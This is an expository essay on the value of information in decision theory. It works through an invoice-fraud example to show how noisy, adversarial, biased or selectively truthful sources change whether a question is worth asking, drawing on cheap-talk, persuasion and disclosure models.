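# Deciding whether to ask when the answer may be false: the value of information from adversarial sources

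## Working out whether a question is worth asking

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. The idea applies whenever someone unsure what to do can either act at once or first consult a source, such as a person, a document, a software tool or another agent. Asking usually takes money or time, and the answer may be false. A source may be wrong by accident, like a thermometer with a loose connection, or deliberately misleading because someone gains from the asker's mistake.

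The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent assumes about the source. The easiest assumption to work with is random noise: errors that happen by chance, serve no one's aim and occur at a rate the agent knows. Engineers usually start there when they calculate the value of inspections and sensors. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, a study of how to compute such values, trace the concept of the value of information to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) credits the same two works for the special case of perfect information. The underlying definition is older. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds it in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and notes that Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good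 also gave it.

### The quantities involved

The calculation starts from a list of states, meaning the ways the world might be that matter to the choice, and a list of actions open to the agent. Each pair of an action a and a state s has a payoff u(a, s), a number for how good the result would be. The agent also has a prior, p(s), which is the probability it gives each state before asking anything. The expected payoff of an action is its payoff in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up. An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest expected payoff:

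Payoff of acting now = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Now suppose the agent can first get a reply r. It needs to know how likely each reply is in each state, p(r | s), and this is where its assumptions about the source come in. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the agent's probabilities after it hears the reply: p(s | r) = p(s) p(r | s) / p(r). For each possible reply the agent works out which action would then be best. It does not yet know which reply it will get, so it averages over them:

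Value of information = Σᵣ p(r) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | r) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

If the source is always right and its answer identifies the state, the agent can pick the best action state by state, and the formula gets simpler:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Neither formula includes the price of the question. Subtracting that price gives the net value, and the agent should ask only if the net value is positive. This subtraction relies on an assumption about attitudes to risk, which *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) spells out. The subtraction is exact if adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble raises the amount the agent would accept in place of the gamble by the same sum. An agent that maximises expected money meets this condition, but someone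 who grows more cautious as they get poorer does not. For them, the price has to be subtracted from each payoff before the value of asking is calculated.

Another assumption is that asking changes only the agent's beliefs and budget. A question that tips off a fraudster also changes the world, so the payoffs should include its effects.

### An invoice that may be fraudulent

Suppose an agent that handles a company's accounts receives an invoice and can pay it or hold it. Paying earns 10 if the invoice is genuine and loses 30 if it is fraudulent. Holding earns 0 either way. The agent thinks the invoice is genuine with probability 0.7.

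Paying has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 and holding has a payoff of 0, so an agent that acts now holds the invoice even though it is probably fine. With two states and two actions, there is always a threshold probability at which the agent switches. Heckerman and colleagues give it as C/(C + B), where C is the loss if the action is a mistake and B is the gain if it is right. Here the threshold is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, so the agent pays only if it is more than 75% sure the invoice is fine.

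A perfect source would let the agent pay the genuine invoices and hold the fraudulent ones, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Acting without asking has an expected payoff of 0, so the perfect answer is worth 7.

That number is useful even if no perfect source exists, because no imperfect answer can be worth more. The most any answer can do is lead the agent to the best action in every state. If a supplier check costs 8, the agent can rule it out without knowing how reliable the check is.

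### Adding accidental errors

Suppose instead that the source gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the invoice is genuine or not. The agent hears "genuine" in two ways: the invoice is genuine and the source got it right, with probability 0.7(1 − e), or the invoice is fraudulent and the source got it wrong, with probability 0.3e. If the agent pays whenever it hears "genuine" and holds otherwise, its expected payoff is

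0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 30 = 7 − 16e

Each percentage point of error costs 0.16, of which 0.09 comes from paying frauds and 0.07 from leaving genuine invoices unpaid. The expression reaches zero at e = 7/16, or about 44%. Above that error rate, the agent does better to hold the invoice whatever answer it gets, so the value of asking is zero.

The value of asking rises above zero once e passes 9/16. The agent should then pay when it hears "fraudulent" and hold when it hears "genuine", which has an expected payoff of 0.7e × 10 − 0.3(1 − e) × 30 = 16e − 9.

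| Error rate e | Chance invoice is genuine after "genuine" | Chance invoice is genuine after "fraudulent" | Best policy | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Pay on "genuine" | 7.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.21 | Pay on "genuine" | 5.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.61 | Pay on "genuine" | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Always hold | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Always hold | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | Pay on "fraudulent" | 0.6 |
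| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Pay on "fraudulent" | 7.0 |

In the bottom row, the source is wrong every time, yet it is worth exactly as much as one that is right every time, because the agent can reverse everything it hears. An answer is useful if it varies with the truth in a way the agent understands. At e = 0.5, the answer is no better than a coin toss. But the agent has to know e, and a source that wanted to do harm would have good reason to vary its error rate.

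The row for e = 0.45 matters more in practice. The answer is some evidence, since hearing "genuine" raises the agent's confidence that the invoice is genuine from 70% to 74%. But the agent needs 75% before it will pay, so it holds the invoice after either answer, as it would have without asking. Friedli and colleagues write the value of information in an equivalent form. For each possible answer, they take the payoff of the best action given that answer and subtract the payoff of the original choice given the same answer, then average the differences. An answer that leaves the original choice in place adds zero to the average, so the question is worth nothing if every possible answer does this.

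The same form also shows why no term can be negative, since the agent can always ignore what it hears. This is the core of what philosophers call Good's theorem, and it relies on the agent being right about how the source behaves.

The cost of asking narrows the useful range of error rates further. If the question costs 1, the agent should ask only when the error rate e is below 37.5% (where 7 − 16e > 1) or above 62.5% (where 16e − 9 > 1).

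### Information gain is a different quantity

An agent that asks whichever question it expects to remove the most uncertainty ignores the payoffs. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and falls towards 0 as one outcome becomes certain. A question's information gain is how much the agent expects the answer to lower the entropy. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) describes a large body of work that picks questions by information gain. It also describes the decision-based measure, which AI researchers have begun to build into language agents.

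A question's information gain can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose the agent also has to file the invoice under one of two departments, each equally likely to be right, and moving a misfiled invoice costs 0.1. Asking about the department gains one bit but is worth only 0.05, because a guess would be wrong half the time. A perfect answer about fraud is worth 7, though it gains only 0.88 bits because the agent already leans one way. An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would ask about the department first.

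Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, studies programs that choose which internal computations to run before they commit to an output, and the mathematics carries over to questions. Tuisov proves that for any fraction, however small, there is a decision problem with two questions that take the same resources to ask, in which the more informative one has less than that fraction of the other's value. The proof uses a fair coin whose outcome barely matters and a lopsided coin whose outcome matters a lot. Both questions are about which action is best, so restricting the agent to relevant questions doesn't prevent this.

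Information gain is still useful. Tuisov also proves that it equals the value of information exactly when the agent's task is to state a probability for each possibility and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other tasks, information gain sets an upper limit on the value of information. If the worst possible loss is L, a question that gains I units of information (in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats) is worth at most L × √(I/2). In the invoice example, the worst loss is 30 and a source with e = 0.45 supplies about 0.004 nats, so its answer is worth at most about 1.4. The true value is 0, so the limit is loose, but it is enough to reject a question that costs 2.

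*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) tested how often the difference between reducing uncertainty and reducing risk matters in medical interviews. It compared two rules for choosing the next question to ask a patient. One minimised uncertainty, and the other minimised a measure of risk that took account of how severe the possible conditions were. Across the same 2,000 partly completed interviews, the rules conflicted in 11.4% of cases, meaning that they picked different questions and each pick was better by its own rule's standard. The simpler uncertainty rule reduced risk by 0.081 on average, about nine tenths of the 0.090 achieved by the risk rule. However, these are scores on the rules' own objectives, and an average can hide a few cases where asking the wrong question is dangerous.

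### Stakes and close calls

The value of a question also depends on how nearly tied the options are before the agent asks. In *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, Delquié (2008) shows that, under quite general conditions, an information source is most valuable when the decision maker is indifferent between the options, and becomes less valuable as the preference for one of them gets stronger.

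In the invoice example, let p be the prior probability that the invoice is genuine. Below the threshold of 0.75, the agent would hold the payment, so a perfect answer is worth 10p, the expected gain from paying genuine invoices. Above the threshold, the agent would pay, so the answer is worth 30(1 − p), the expected loss it avoids. This value peaks at 7.5 when p = 0.75 and falls to 0.3 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, the answer is worth 5.

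Noisy sources are also more useful when the agent is close to a tie between its options. At exactly p = 0.75, the agent has no initial preference for the evidence to overcome, so any evidence can change its choice. The value of a noisy answer is then 7.5 − 15e for any error rate e below one half, and the dead zone between 7/16 and 9/16 disappears.

Larger stakes raise the value of a question when every payoff grows in proportion. If the invoice is a hundred times bigger, a perfect answer is worth 700, while the phone call to the supplier costs the same as before. But if only the loss from fraud grows, from 30 to 300, a perfect answer is still worth 7, because the agent would have held the invoice anyway and gains only the income from genuine ones. The agent can tolerate much less error, however. Paying on "genuine" now has an expected payoff of 7 − 97e, where e is the error rate, and this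 reaches zero at an error rate of about 7%, down from 44%. A bigger possible loss can therefore be a reason not to ask a mediocre source and to stay with the safe action.

### Questions that pay only in combination

This calculation assumes that the question is the last one the agent asks before acting. Decision analysts call such a calculation myopic, and it can misjudge whether the question is worth asking.

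Suppose an invoice is genuine exactly when the bank account printed on it is the one the supplier really uses. The agent can look up either account number, or both. Learning only one leaves its probability that the invoice is genuine at 0.7. A myopic agent, which considers each lookup separately, therefore values each at zero and holds the invoice. Doing both lookups would show for certain whether the invoice is genuine, which is worth 7.

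Noisy sources can produce a milder version of the same effect. One answer with e = 0.45 is worth nothing, as the table shows. Two such answers with independent errors are worth about 0.3 as a pair, because hearing "genuine" twice raises the agent's probability of "genuine" to 78%, which is over the threshold.

The correct calculation compares acting now with asking each available question and then continuing in the best way after every possible answer. Tuisov writes this out as a recursion that works backwards from the last question the agent could ask. The recursion is hard to compute because the possible sequences of questions multiply with every question added. Heckerman and colleagues offer a shortcut for cases where no single question has a positive net value. The agent ranks the questions by net value, then works out the net value of asking the top two together, the top three, and so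 on. If any of these bundles has a positive net value, the agent asks the first question in the ranking, updates, and starts again. For long lists, Heckerman and colleagues approximate the combined weight of the evidence with a normal distribution, which avoids going through every pattern of answers. The shortcut examines only one ordering, so it can still miss good combinations.

It's not clear how much the myopic error worsens decisions in typical problems. Heckerman and colleagues noted that few people had studied this. They cited a 1968 study by Gorry in which an expert system for congenital heart disease lost no significant accuracy by looking only one test ahead, but that is one system in one branch of medicine. An agent should probably be more careful when an answer is informative only in comparison with another, as with the account numbers.

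### How hard the full calculation is

The calculation for one question with a few possible answers is simple enough to do by hand. For many questions, there is good reason to think that no general shortcut exists.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, study the case in which the payoffs are fixed and known. They prove that computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, among the hardest problems of counting solutions, even in "naive Bayes" models, where the observations are independent of each other once the state is known. Choosing the best k observations is harder still in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables and are otherwise easy to reason about. They found efficient exact methods for chains, where each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, as with successive readings from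 one sensor.

Some decisions have several stages, where the agent acts, chance intervenes, and the agent acts again. For these decisions, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (October 2026) prove in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that it is NP-complete to decide whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold, even if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They prove this by converting a classic problem, choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible, into a decision problem whose value of perfect information equals the best coverage. It follows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an estimate that is more than about 63% of the true value without exceeding it.

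In that result, Berker and colleagues use "value" to mean the largest *ratio* by which perfect information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, over all payoffs that are zero or more. For a choice shaped like the invoice, with two states and two actions, that ratio is 2. With the invoice's actual payoffs, raised by 30 so that none is negative, perfect information takes the agent from 30 to 37, a ratio of about 1.23. The theorem is therefore about how much an information structure could ever matter, while the hardness results for fixed payoffs come from Krause and Guestrin. The largest ratio can be calculated quickly if, at each decision point, only a limited number of situations look alike to the agent.

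When exact calculation isn't feasible, the usual alternative is to sample possible answers at random, find the best action after each, and average the results. Friedli and colleagues point out that this is inefficient when the answers that would change the decision are rare, because most samples then contribute nothing. An agent that expects nearly every invoice to pass a check faces this problem.

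### The procedure

1. List the actions, the states that affect which action is best, and the payoff of each action in each state. Use the same units for the payoffs and for the cost of asking.
2. Assign a prior probability to each state, and find the best action now and its expected payoff. For the invoice this is holding, at 0.
3. Calculate the value of perfect information. If the question costs at least that much (7 for the invoice), drop it.
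4. Write down how likely each answer is in each state. This step needs an assumption about how the source comes to give false answers, such as a fixed error rate e.
5. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior after each possible answer, and then the best action given that posterior. If the action from step 2 remains best after every answer, the question on its own is worth nothing.
6. Otherwise, average the best expected payoffs over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability, and subtract the payoff from step 2. Then subtract the cost of asking. For an invoice check with a 10% error rate and a cost of 1, the net value is 5.4 − 1 = 4.4.
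7. If no single question has a positive net value, try pairs and longer sequences, starting with answers that the agent would need to compare with one another.
8. Ask the question with the highest positive net value, or the first question of a sequence that pays. Replace the prior with the posterior and return to step 2. If nothing pays, act.

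## Choosing a model of how answers may be false

An agent's corruption model is its assumption about how answers come to be false. One such model is a fixed error rate, which specifies how likely each answer is in each state. It suits a clerk who sometimes misreads a ledger, but not someone who profits when the agent gets the invoice wrong. Two sources that are wrong equally often can differ greatly in value, depending on who decides when an answer is false and what that person wants.

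### A source that may be an adversary

Suppose the agent can phone the supplier to ask about the invoice. With probability q, a saboteur has taken over the line. Otherwise an honest clerk picks up and always gives the right answer. The agent can't tell the two apart, and q is the same whether or not the invoice is genuine. The saboteur is an adversarial source, meaning that he knows the truth and how the agent reacts to each answer, and gives whichever answer harms the company most.

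If the agent pays on "genuine" and holds on "fraudulent", it earns 7 on average when the clerk answers. When the saboteur answers, it holds every genuine invoice and pays every fraudulent one, for an average of −0.3 × 30 = −9. Its overall expected payoff is

7(1 − q) − 9q = 7 − 16q

This is the formula for random noise with q in place of e, and it also reaches zero at 7/16. The two models differ above 9/16, where an agent facing random noise can profit by reversing what it hears. Reversing fails against the saboteur. The clerk tells the truth, so an agent that reverses the clerk's answers pays every fraudulent invoice and holds every genuine one. The saboteur knows that the agent reverses, so he tells the truth too, with the same result. Reversing therefore earns −9 whatever q is. Ignoring the call and holding earns 0, so the call is worth nothing from q = 7/16 to q = 1.

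Acting at random doesn't help the agent either. Let x be the probability that it pays after "genuine" and y the probability that it pays after "fraudulent". If x is at least as large as y, the saboteur can reduce the expected payoff to (7 − 16q)x + (16q − 9)y, but no lower. Above q = 7/16 the first coefficient is negative. The second may be positive, but y cannot exceed x and the two coefficients add up to −2, so the best choice is x = y = 0, which means never paying. If y is larger than x, the lowest expected payoff is 7x − 9y, which is always negative. This reasoning follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible expected payoff is highest.

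The saboteur can make the answer useless without knowing the agent's policy. At q = 0.6 he can lie in five calls out of six, which brings the overall error rate to 50%, so no policy can profit from the answer. The model does assume that he can vary his answers. If a faulty program randomly swapped answers 60% of the time, the agent could profit by reversing them.

A naive agent that always follows the answer does much worse. At q = 0.6 it gets 7 − 9.6 = −2.6, which is less than the −2 it would get by paying every invoice without calling anyone.

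Accidental errors make the threshold stricter. If the honest clerk is wrong 10% of the time, the value of the call is 5.4 − 14.4q, which reaches zero at q = 37.5%.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a similar problem, in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In its models, people become credible by being reliable over time, and may later exploit that reputation. A single phone call gives the agent no record to go on, so it has to get q from elsewhere.

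### An adversary who appears only with fraud

A source often has a reason to lie only if something is wrong. Suppose a call about a genuine invoice always reaches an honest clerk, but a fraudster sometimes prints an accomplice's phone number on the invoice. Let r be the probability that a call about a fraudulent invoice reaches an accomplice, who says "genuine".

The agent still earns 7 on average from genuine invoices, because nobody lies about those. It loses 30 when the invoice is fraudulent and an accomplice answers, which happens with probability 0.3r. The call is therefore worth 7 − 9r when r is below 7/9, or about 78%. Above that, 7 − 9r is negative, so the agent holds regardless of the answer.

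The agent can now trust an answer of "fraudulent" completely, since nobody gives it about a genuine invoice. An answer of "genuine" raises the agent's probability that the invoice is genuine to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3r), which is about 80% at r = 0.6.

| Value of e, q or r | Random errors (e) | Possible saboteur (q) | Accomplice only with fraud (r) | Naive agent, possible saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
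| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | −5.8 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | −9.0 |

The accomplice looks like the milder threat in the table because r counts only fraudulent invoices. Suppose an audit of past calls finds that 18% of all answers were false. If the error rate was the same for genuine and fraudulent invoices, the next call is worth 7 − 16 × 0.18, or about 4.1. If all the errors were on fraudulent invoices, then r = 0.6 and the call is worth only 1.6. If a share m of all answers is false and every false answer hides a fraud, the value is 7 − 30m, which reaches zero at about 23%. The agent therefore needs to know how often the source is wrong in each state, not just its overall accuracy.

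The formula 7 − 9r also covers sources who aren't hostile. A sales clerk on commission wants every invoice paid and always says "genuine", which does no harm when it's true. If such a clerk answers the call with probability r and an honest one answers otherwise, the call is again worth 7 − 9r. When r is 0.4, the call is worth 3.4 if the bad source only wants the commission and 0.6 if he wants to do damage.

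*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies this mixture when the interested party also designs the report. In its example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports whether the economy is good or bad. With some probability, called credibility, the bank carries out the report as announced. Otherwise the leader picks the message. The firm starts out 50% sure that the economy is good and makes a large investment only if it becomes at least 75% sure.

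When credibility is exactly 2/3, the leader's best strategy is to announce a fully revealing report and have the bank say "good" whenever she interferes. The firm is then 75% sure after hearing "good", and it earns 1/3 on average, compared with 1/4 without a report. Just below 2/3, hearing "good" no longer makes the firm sure enough to reach its threshold, so the report is worth nothing to it. The report is also worth nothing to the firm at full credibility, because the leader can then choose a vaguer report that leads the firm to make at least a small investment whatever it hears. Average investment rises, but the firm's profit drops back to 1/4. So a more reliable institution can be less useful to the listener if an interested party decides what it will report.

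### Sources with known interests

The agent may know who is answering and what they want. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023), a review of formal models of communication, starts with a case in which talk has no effect. The source always wants the same action and can say anything without penalty. If one answer made that action more likely, the source would give it in every state, so the answer would carry no information. This is the r = 1 row of the table.

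Answers become useful again if the source shares some of the agent's losses. Suppose a purchasing manager knows whether the invoice is genuine. She gains 2 whenever the agent pays, but her budget bears 3 of the 30 lost to a fraud. Lying about a fraud would earn her 2 and cost her 3, so she tells the truth and her answer is worth the full 7. If her gain from payment rises to 4, she lies about every fraud and her answer is worth nothing. Little finds a similar threshold in a general model with two states, where the source can report honestly as long as it puts at least as much weight on the receiver's payoff as on getting the action it wants.

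A small conflict of interest may destroy no information when only two answers are possible, but it destroys some when the source can shade its answer by small amounts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much information can survive. Its model is the standard one for cheap talk, which means messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the listener can't check.

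In one example, a contractor knows the right budget for a job, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The agent hears the contractor's message and sets the budget. The agent's loss is the square of the distance between the budget it sets and the right figure. The contractor's loss is the square of the distance between that budget and a figure 10 above the right one.

Exact reporting can't last. If the agent believed the contractor's figures, the contractor would add 10 to each of them. If the agent then subtracted 10, the contractor would add 20. A rougher kind of honesty does survive:

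1. The contractor says "small job" if the right figure is below 30 and "big job" if it is above.
2. The agent budgets 15 for a small job and 65 for a big one, the averages of the two ranges.
3. A contractor whose job needs exactly 30 would like a budget of 40. Both budgets on offer are 25 away from that, so he has no reason to prefer either message.
4. Contractors with smaller jobs prefer 15 and those with bigger jobs prefer 65, so nobody gains by sending the other message.

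This is an equilibrium, meaning each side does the best it can given what the other does. Without any message, the agent would budget 50, with an average squared error of 833. The two messages reduce the error to 308, so the contractor's answer is worth 525, or 63% of the value of a perfect answer.

Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes. If the right figure lies between 0 and 1 and the contractor wants b more, the two ranges meet at 1/2 − 2b. With more ranges, each is 4b longer than the one before. In the example that difference is 40, which leaves no room for a third range. If the contractor wants 25 or more above the right figure, even two ranges don't fit, and the agent learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria in a wider class of such problems always divide the possible truths into ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021),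 in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found some incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

Cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the contractor's words are unrelated to the truth and the agent ignores them. So an agent trying to put a number on a question can work out from the contractor's interests the most it could learn, but not how much it will learn. Wolitzky notes that Crawford and Sobel argued informally for expecting the most informative equilibrium, which both sides prefer in this example, and that later work gives this some formal support.

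### Why an opponent's answers are worth nothing

If the source's gain is always exactly the agent's loss, every equilibrium gives the agent the same payoff as acting without asking. The agent can guarantee itself at least this much by ignoring the answer, and the source can hold it to this much by babbling, which means giving answers unrelated to the truth. Asking is therefore not worth any positive price.

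This argument holds only when the payoffs are exact opposites, which isn't the case for most self-interested sources. For example, a supplier seeking payment wants the same outcome as the agent whenever his invoice is genuine. Wolitzky also points out that the result can fail when the two sides rank the actions in opposite orders but by different margins.

Even a source who always wants a sale may answer some questions usefully. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller offers two goods to a buyer who will buy at most one. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer and only wants to sell something. Asking whether a good is worth buying doesn't help the buyer, but asking which good is better can get an honest answer, because the seller doesn't care which one sells. That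 answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and is worth about 0.10 to the buyer.

It is unclear how far to rely on this. If the seller earned slightly more on one of the goods, that difference could decide his answer. Wolitzky raises this worry more generally about equilibria in which the source is indifferent. An agent that asks for a comparison should check that the source has no stake in the result.

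### When a biased adviser is worth consulting

A different argument for listening to biased people comes from political science. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational decision maker can do best by seeking advice biased towards the option they already favour, even if that advice is no easier to get than any other. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. The reasoning is that a recommendation against an adviser's known bias is a strong warning that a neutral adviser can't give.

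Suppose the agent thinks the invoice is genuine with probability 0.9, so it leans towards paying. An adviser checks the paperwork and finds it clean, doubtful or alarming, but only has time to say "pay" or "hold".

| Paperwork | Chance if genuine | Chance if fraudulent | Neutral adviser | Adviser biased towards paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.20 | "Pay" | "Pay" |
| Doubtful | 0.28 | 0.40 | "Hold" | "Pay" |
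| Alarming | 0.02 | 0.40 | "Hold" | "Hold" |

The neutral adviser recommends whichever action the paperwork alone supports. When he says "hold", the agent's probability that the invoice is genuine falls to 77%, still above the 75% it needs to pay, so it pays and his advice is worth nothing. The biased adviser says "hold" only when the paperwork is alarming. Her "hold" lowers the probability to 31%, so the agent withholds payment, and her advice is worth about 1.0.

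Her advantage depends on which way the agent leans. At the original prior of 0.7, the agent leans towards holding, and her advice is worth about 1.5, compared with 3.1 for the neutral adviser's. Her advantage also depends on the adviser being limited to a one-word answer. If the neutral adviser could report which of the three grades he found, his report would be worth as much as the better of the two recommendations at either prior.

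The example also assumes that the adviser applies a slanted standard consistently, so it doesn't support consulting an adviser who invents her recommendation to get her way. When advisers choose their words strategically, the trade-off is between bias and knowledge. *The Choice of Political Advisors*, by Migrow, Park and Squintani, models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser who knows less, a more biased one who knows more, or both. They find that the leader's best choice can reverse as the bias grows, so "take the least biased adviser" isn't a safe rule.

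### Sources that tell only selected truths

A source can mislead an agent without saying anything false. Suppose a supplier has inspection results for five past deliveries. Each delivery passed with probability 0.8 if the supplier is genuine and 0.5 if he is a fraudster. The agent sees one result, a pass.

If the agent drew that result at random, its probability that the invoice is genuine rises from 70% to 79% and it should pay. Seeing one random result is worth 1.1. But if the supplier chose which result to show, the pass is weak evidence, because about 97% of fraudsters have at least one pass to show. The probability rises only to 71%, so the agent should hold and the result is worth nothing. An agent that treats the chosen result as random pays almost every time and loses 1.7 on average.

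The agent can fix this by asking for all five results and counting any missing one as a failure. It should then pay if it sees at least four passes, and the answer is worth about 3.5. The supplier still chooses which results to show, but this no longer helps him.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed the general argument behind this, which economists call unravelling. Little gives a simple version. The source knows a quality score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the agent to think the score is high. It can prove the score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Suppose only sources with scores above 0.5 speak. The agent then assumes that a silent source has a score between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average. But a source with a score of 0.4 would rather prove it than have the agent assume 0.25, so it speaks too. This lowers the agent's estimate for the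 sources that remain silent, which gives those with lower scores a reason to speak. This continues until the agent takes silence to mean the lowest possible score, so it learns the score even when the source would rather hide it.

For this to work, the agent has to know that the source has the evidence and which way the source wants to sway it. The source must be able to prove the score with little or no effort, and must be unable to fake it. The agent also has to draw a sufficiently unfavorable conclusion when the source stays silent.

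Honest sources may sometimes lack evidence. Suppose a genuine supplier has a signed delivery receipt with probability d, and a fraudster never has one. At the original prior of 0.7, asking for the receipt is worth 7d. The agent pays only when it sees a receipt, so it never pays a fraudster, but it turns away some genuine suppliers. If the prior is instead 0.9 and d is 0.5, a supplier who shows no receipt is still genuine with probability 82%. The agent then pays whether or not it sees a receipt, so asking for one is worth nothing.

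If a fraudster can forge a receipt with probability f, asking at the original prior is worth 7d − 9f when that is positive. Setting d = 1 gives the accomplice formula. If every fraudster can forge a receipt (f = 1), the receipt is no better than the supplier's word.

Unravelling can also stop early when the source is allowed to be vague. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a buyer gains the quality minus 60 by buying. Knowing the exact quality would be worth 8 to the buyer. But every seller whose product has a quality of 20 or more can truthfully say "at least 20". The average quality among these products is 60, so a buyer who buys when indifferent will buy. A seller whose product has a quality of 90 makes the sale anyway and has no reason to be more precise. The buyer's average gain is zero, so the answer is worth nothing to the buyer.

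*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows when this kind of outcome can last. The best outcome a source could achieve by committing in advance to a reporting rule is also an equilibrium without that commitment, provided that in every state the source gets at least what full disclosure would give it. The vague sellers meet that condition. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the buyer reads "at least 20" as exactly 20. An agent that can set its terms beforehand should therefore say that it will act only on a precise figure.

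Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, fixes how much information the decision maker receives, using measures such as the expected fall in entropy, and compares the most and least helpful ways of supplying it. If the information is chosen to help, even a small amount has positive value, but if it is chosen to be as useless as possible, small amounts almost always have none, even though all of it is true. In the invoice example, a source could expose 22% of the frauds with certainty and say nothing about the rest. That supplies about 0.12 bits but has no value, because the agent would have held the exposed frauds anyway, and silence raises its probability that the invoice is genuine only to 75%, just too low to give it a reason to pay. A helpful source could make the same 0.12 bits worth about 2.7.

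### Do people allow for a seller's motives?

All of this assumes that the agent considers why the source is telling it something. *The Benefit in Free Information Disclosure When Selling Information to People* (Alkoby and Sarne, 2017) tests whether people do this when they buy information.

In one model, a seller knows how a gamble will turn out and can sell that knowledge. Before the sale, the seller can also rule out some possible outcomes for free. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to pay −100, 0 or 100, and declining it pays 0. Knowing the outcome is worth 33.3. If the seller truthfully rules out 0, knowing which of the other two will occur is worth 50. A seller can exploit this by ruling out 0 and charging 50 whenever 0 will not occur, and otherwise ruling out nothing and charging 33.3.

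If the seller has ruled out nothing, a buyer who thinks about the seller's motives infers that the outcome is 0 and has nothing left to buy. The seller then earns 50 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 33.3, the same as before. Alkoby and Sarne prove that free disclosure never raises the seller's expected profit against buyers who reason this way.

They then ran the game with 300 people recruited online, who made 20 decisions each. In every round, a player saw a box and a list of three to seven equally likely prizes, some of them negative. The player could pay to learn the prize before deciding whether to open the box. One group got no free information about the prize. For a second group, the program crossed out some of the prizes, and the instructions said this was done by a seller who profited from sales. The screen showed these players the seller's running profit.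 A third group saw the same kind of crossing out, but the instructions described it as help from the system.

| Group | Seller's average profit per game | Purchases in 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No free disclosure | 57.2 | 1,030 |
| Disclosure by a seller with a stated profit motive | 73.6 | 1,206 |
| Disclosure described as help | 77.4 | 1,189 |

Disclosure raised the seller's profit by 29% when players knew about the profit motive and by 35% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alkoby and Sarne conclude that people mostly failed to consider the seller's strategy. Players also made ordinary mistakes in valuing information, getting only 69% of decisions right without disclosure, but their error rates changed little when disclosure began.

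There is good evidence that people fell for the tactic, but it is less clear why. Players who saw the seller's profit may have been suspicious without knowing how to correct for the seller's motive, which requires working out which prizes the seller would have crossed out in every other case. The experimenters also set the prices, so the study doesn't show how much a seller who chose both the price and the disclosure could earn.

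### Matching the model to the source

An agent choosing a corruption model needs to know whether the source can say false things. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two groups. In the first, people can withhold information but not lie, which suits signed records and other things the agent can check. In the second, they can say anything, which suits an ordinary phone call.

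Many real cases fall in between, because lying is possible but costly. According to Little's review, cost alone can separate honest sources from dishonest ones if sending the message costs an honest source less than it gains by being believed, and costs a dishonest source more than it gains. Suppose a fraudster stands to gain 30. A document that costs him 40 to fake is good evidence, provided a genuine supplier can get it cheaply. If faking it costs him only 5, the document is poor evidence because he would still profit from the lie.

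In other models, the source commits to a reporting rule before it knows the truth, as the central bank does when it is fully credible. These models fit an inspection body with a published protocol. Little considers full commitment a stretch for most conversations between individuals, though he notes that the conclusions partly hold when there is a small chance that the source departs from its rule.

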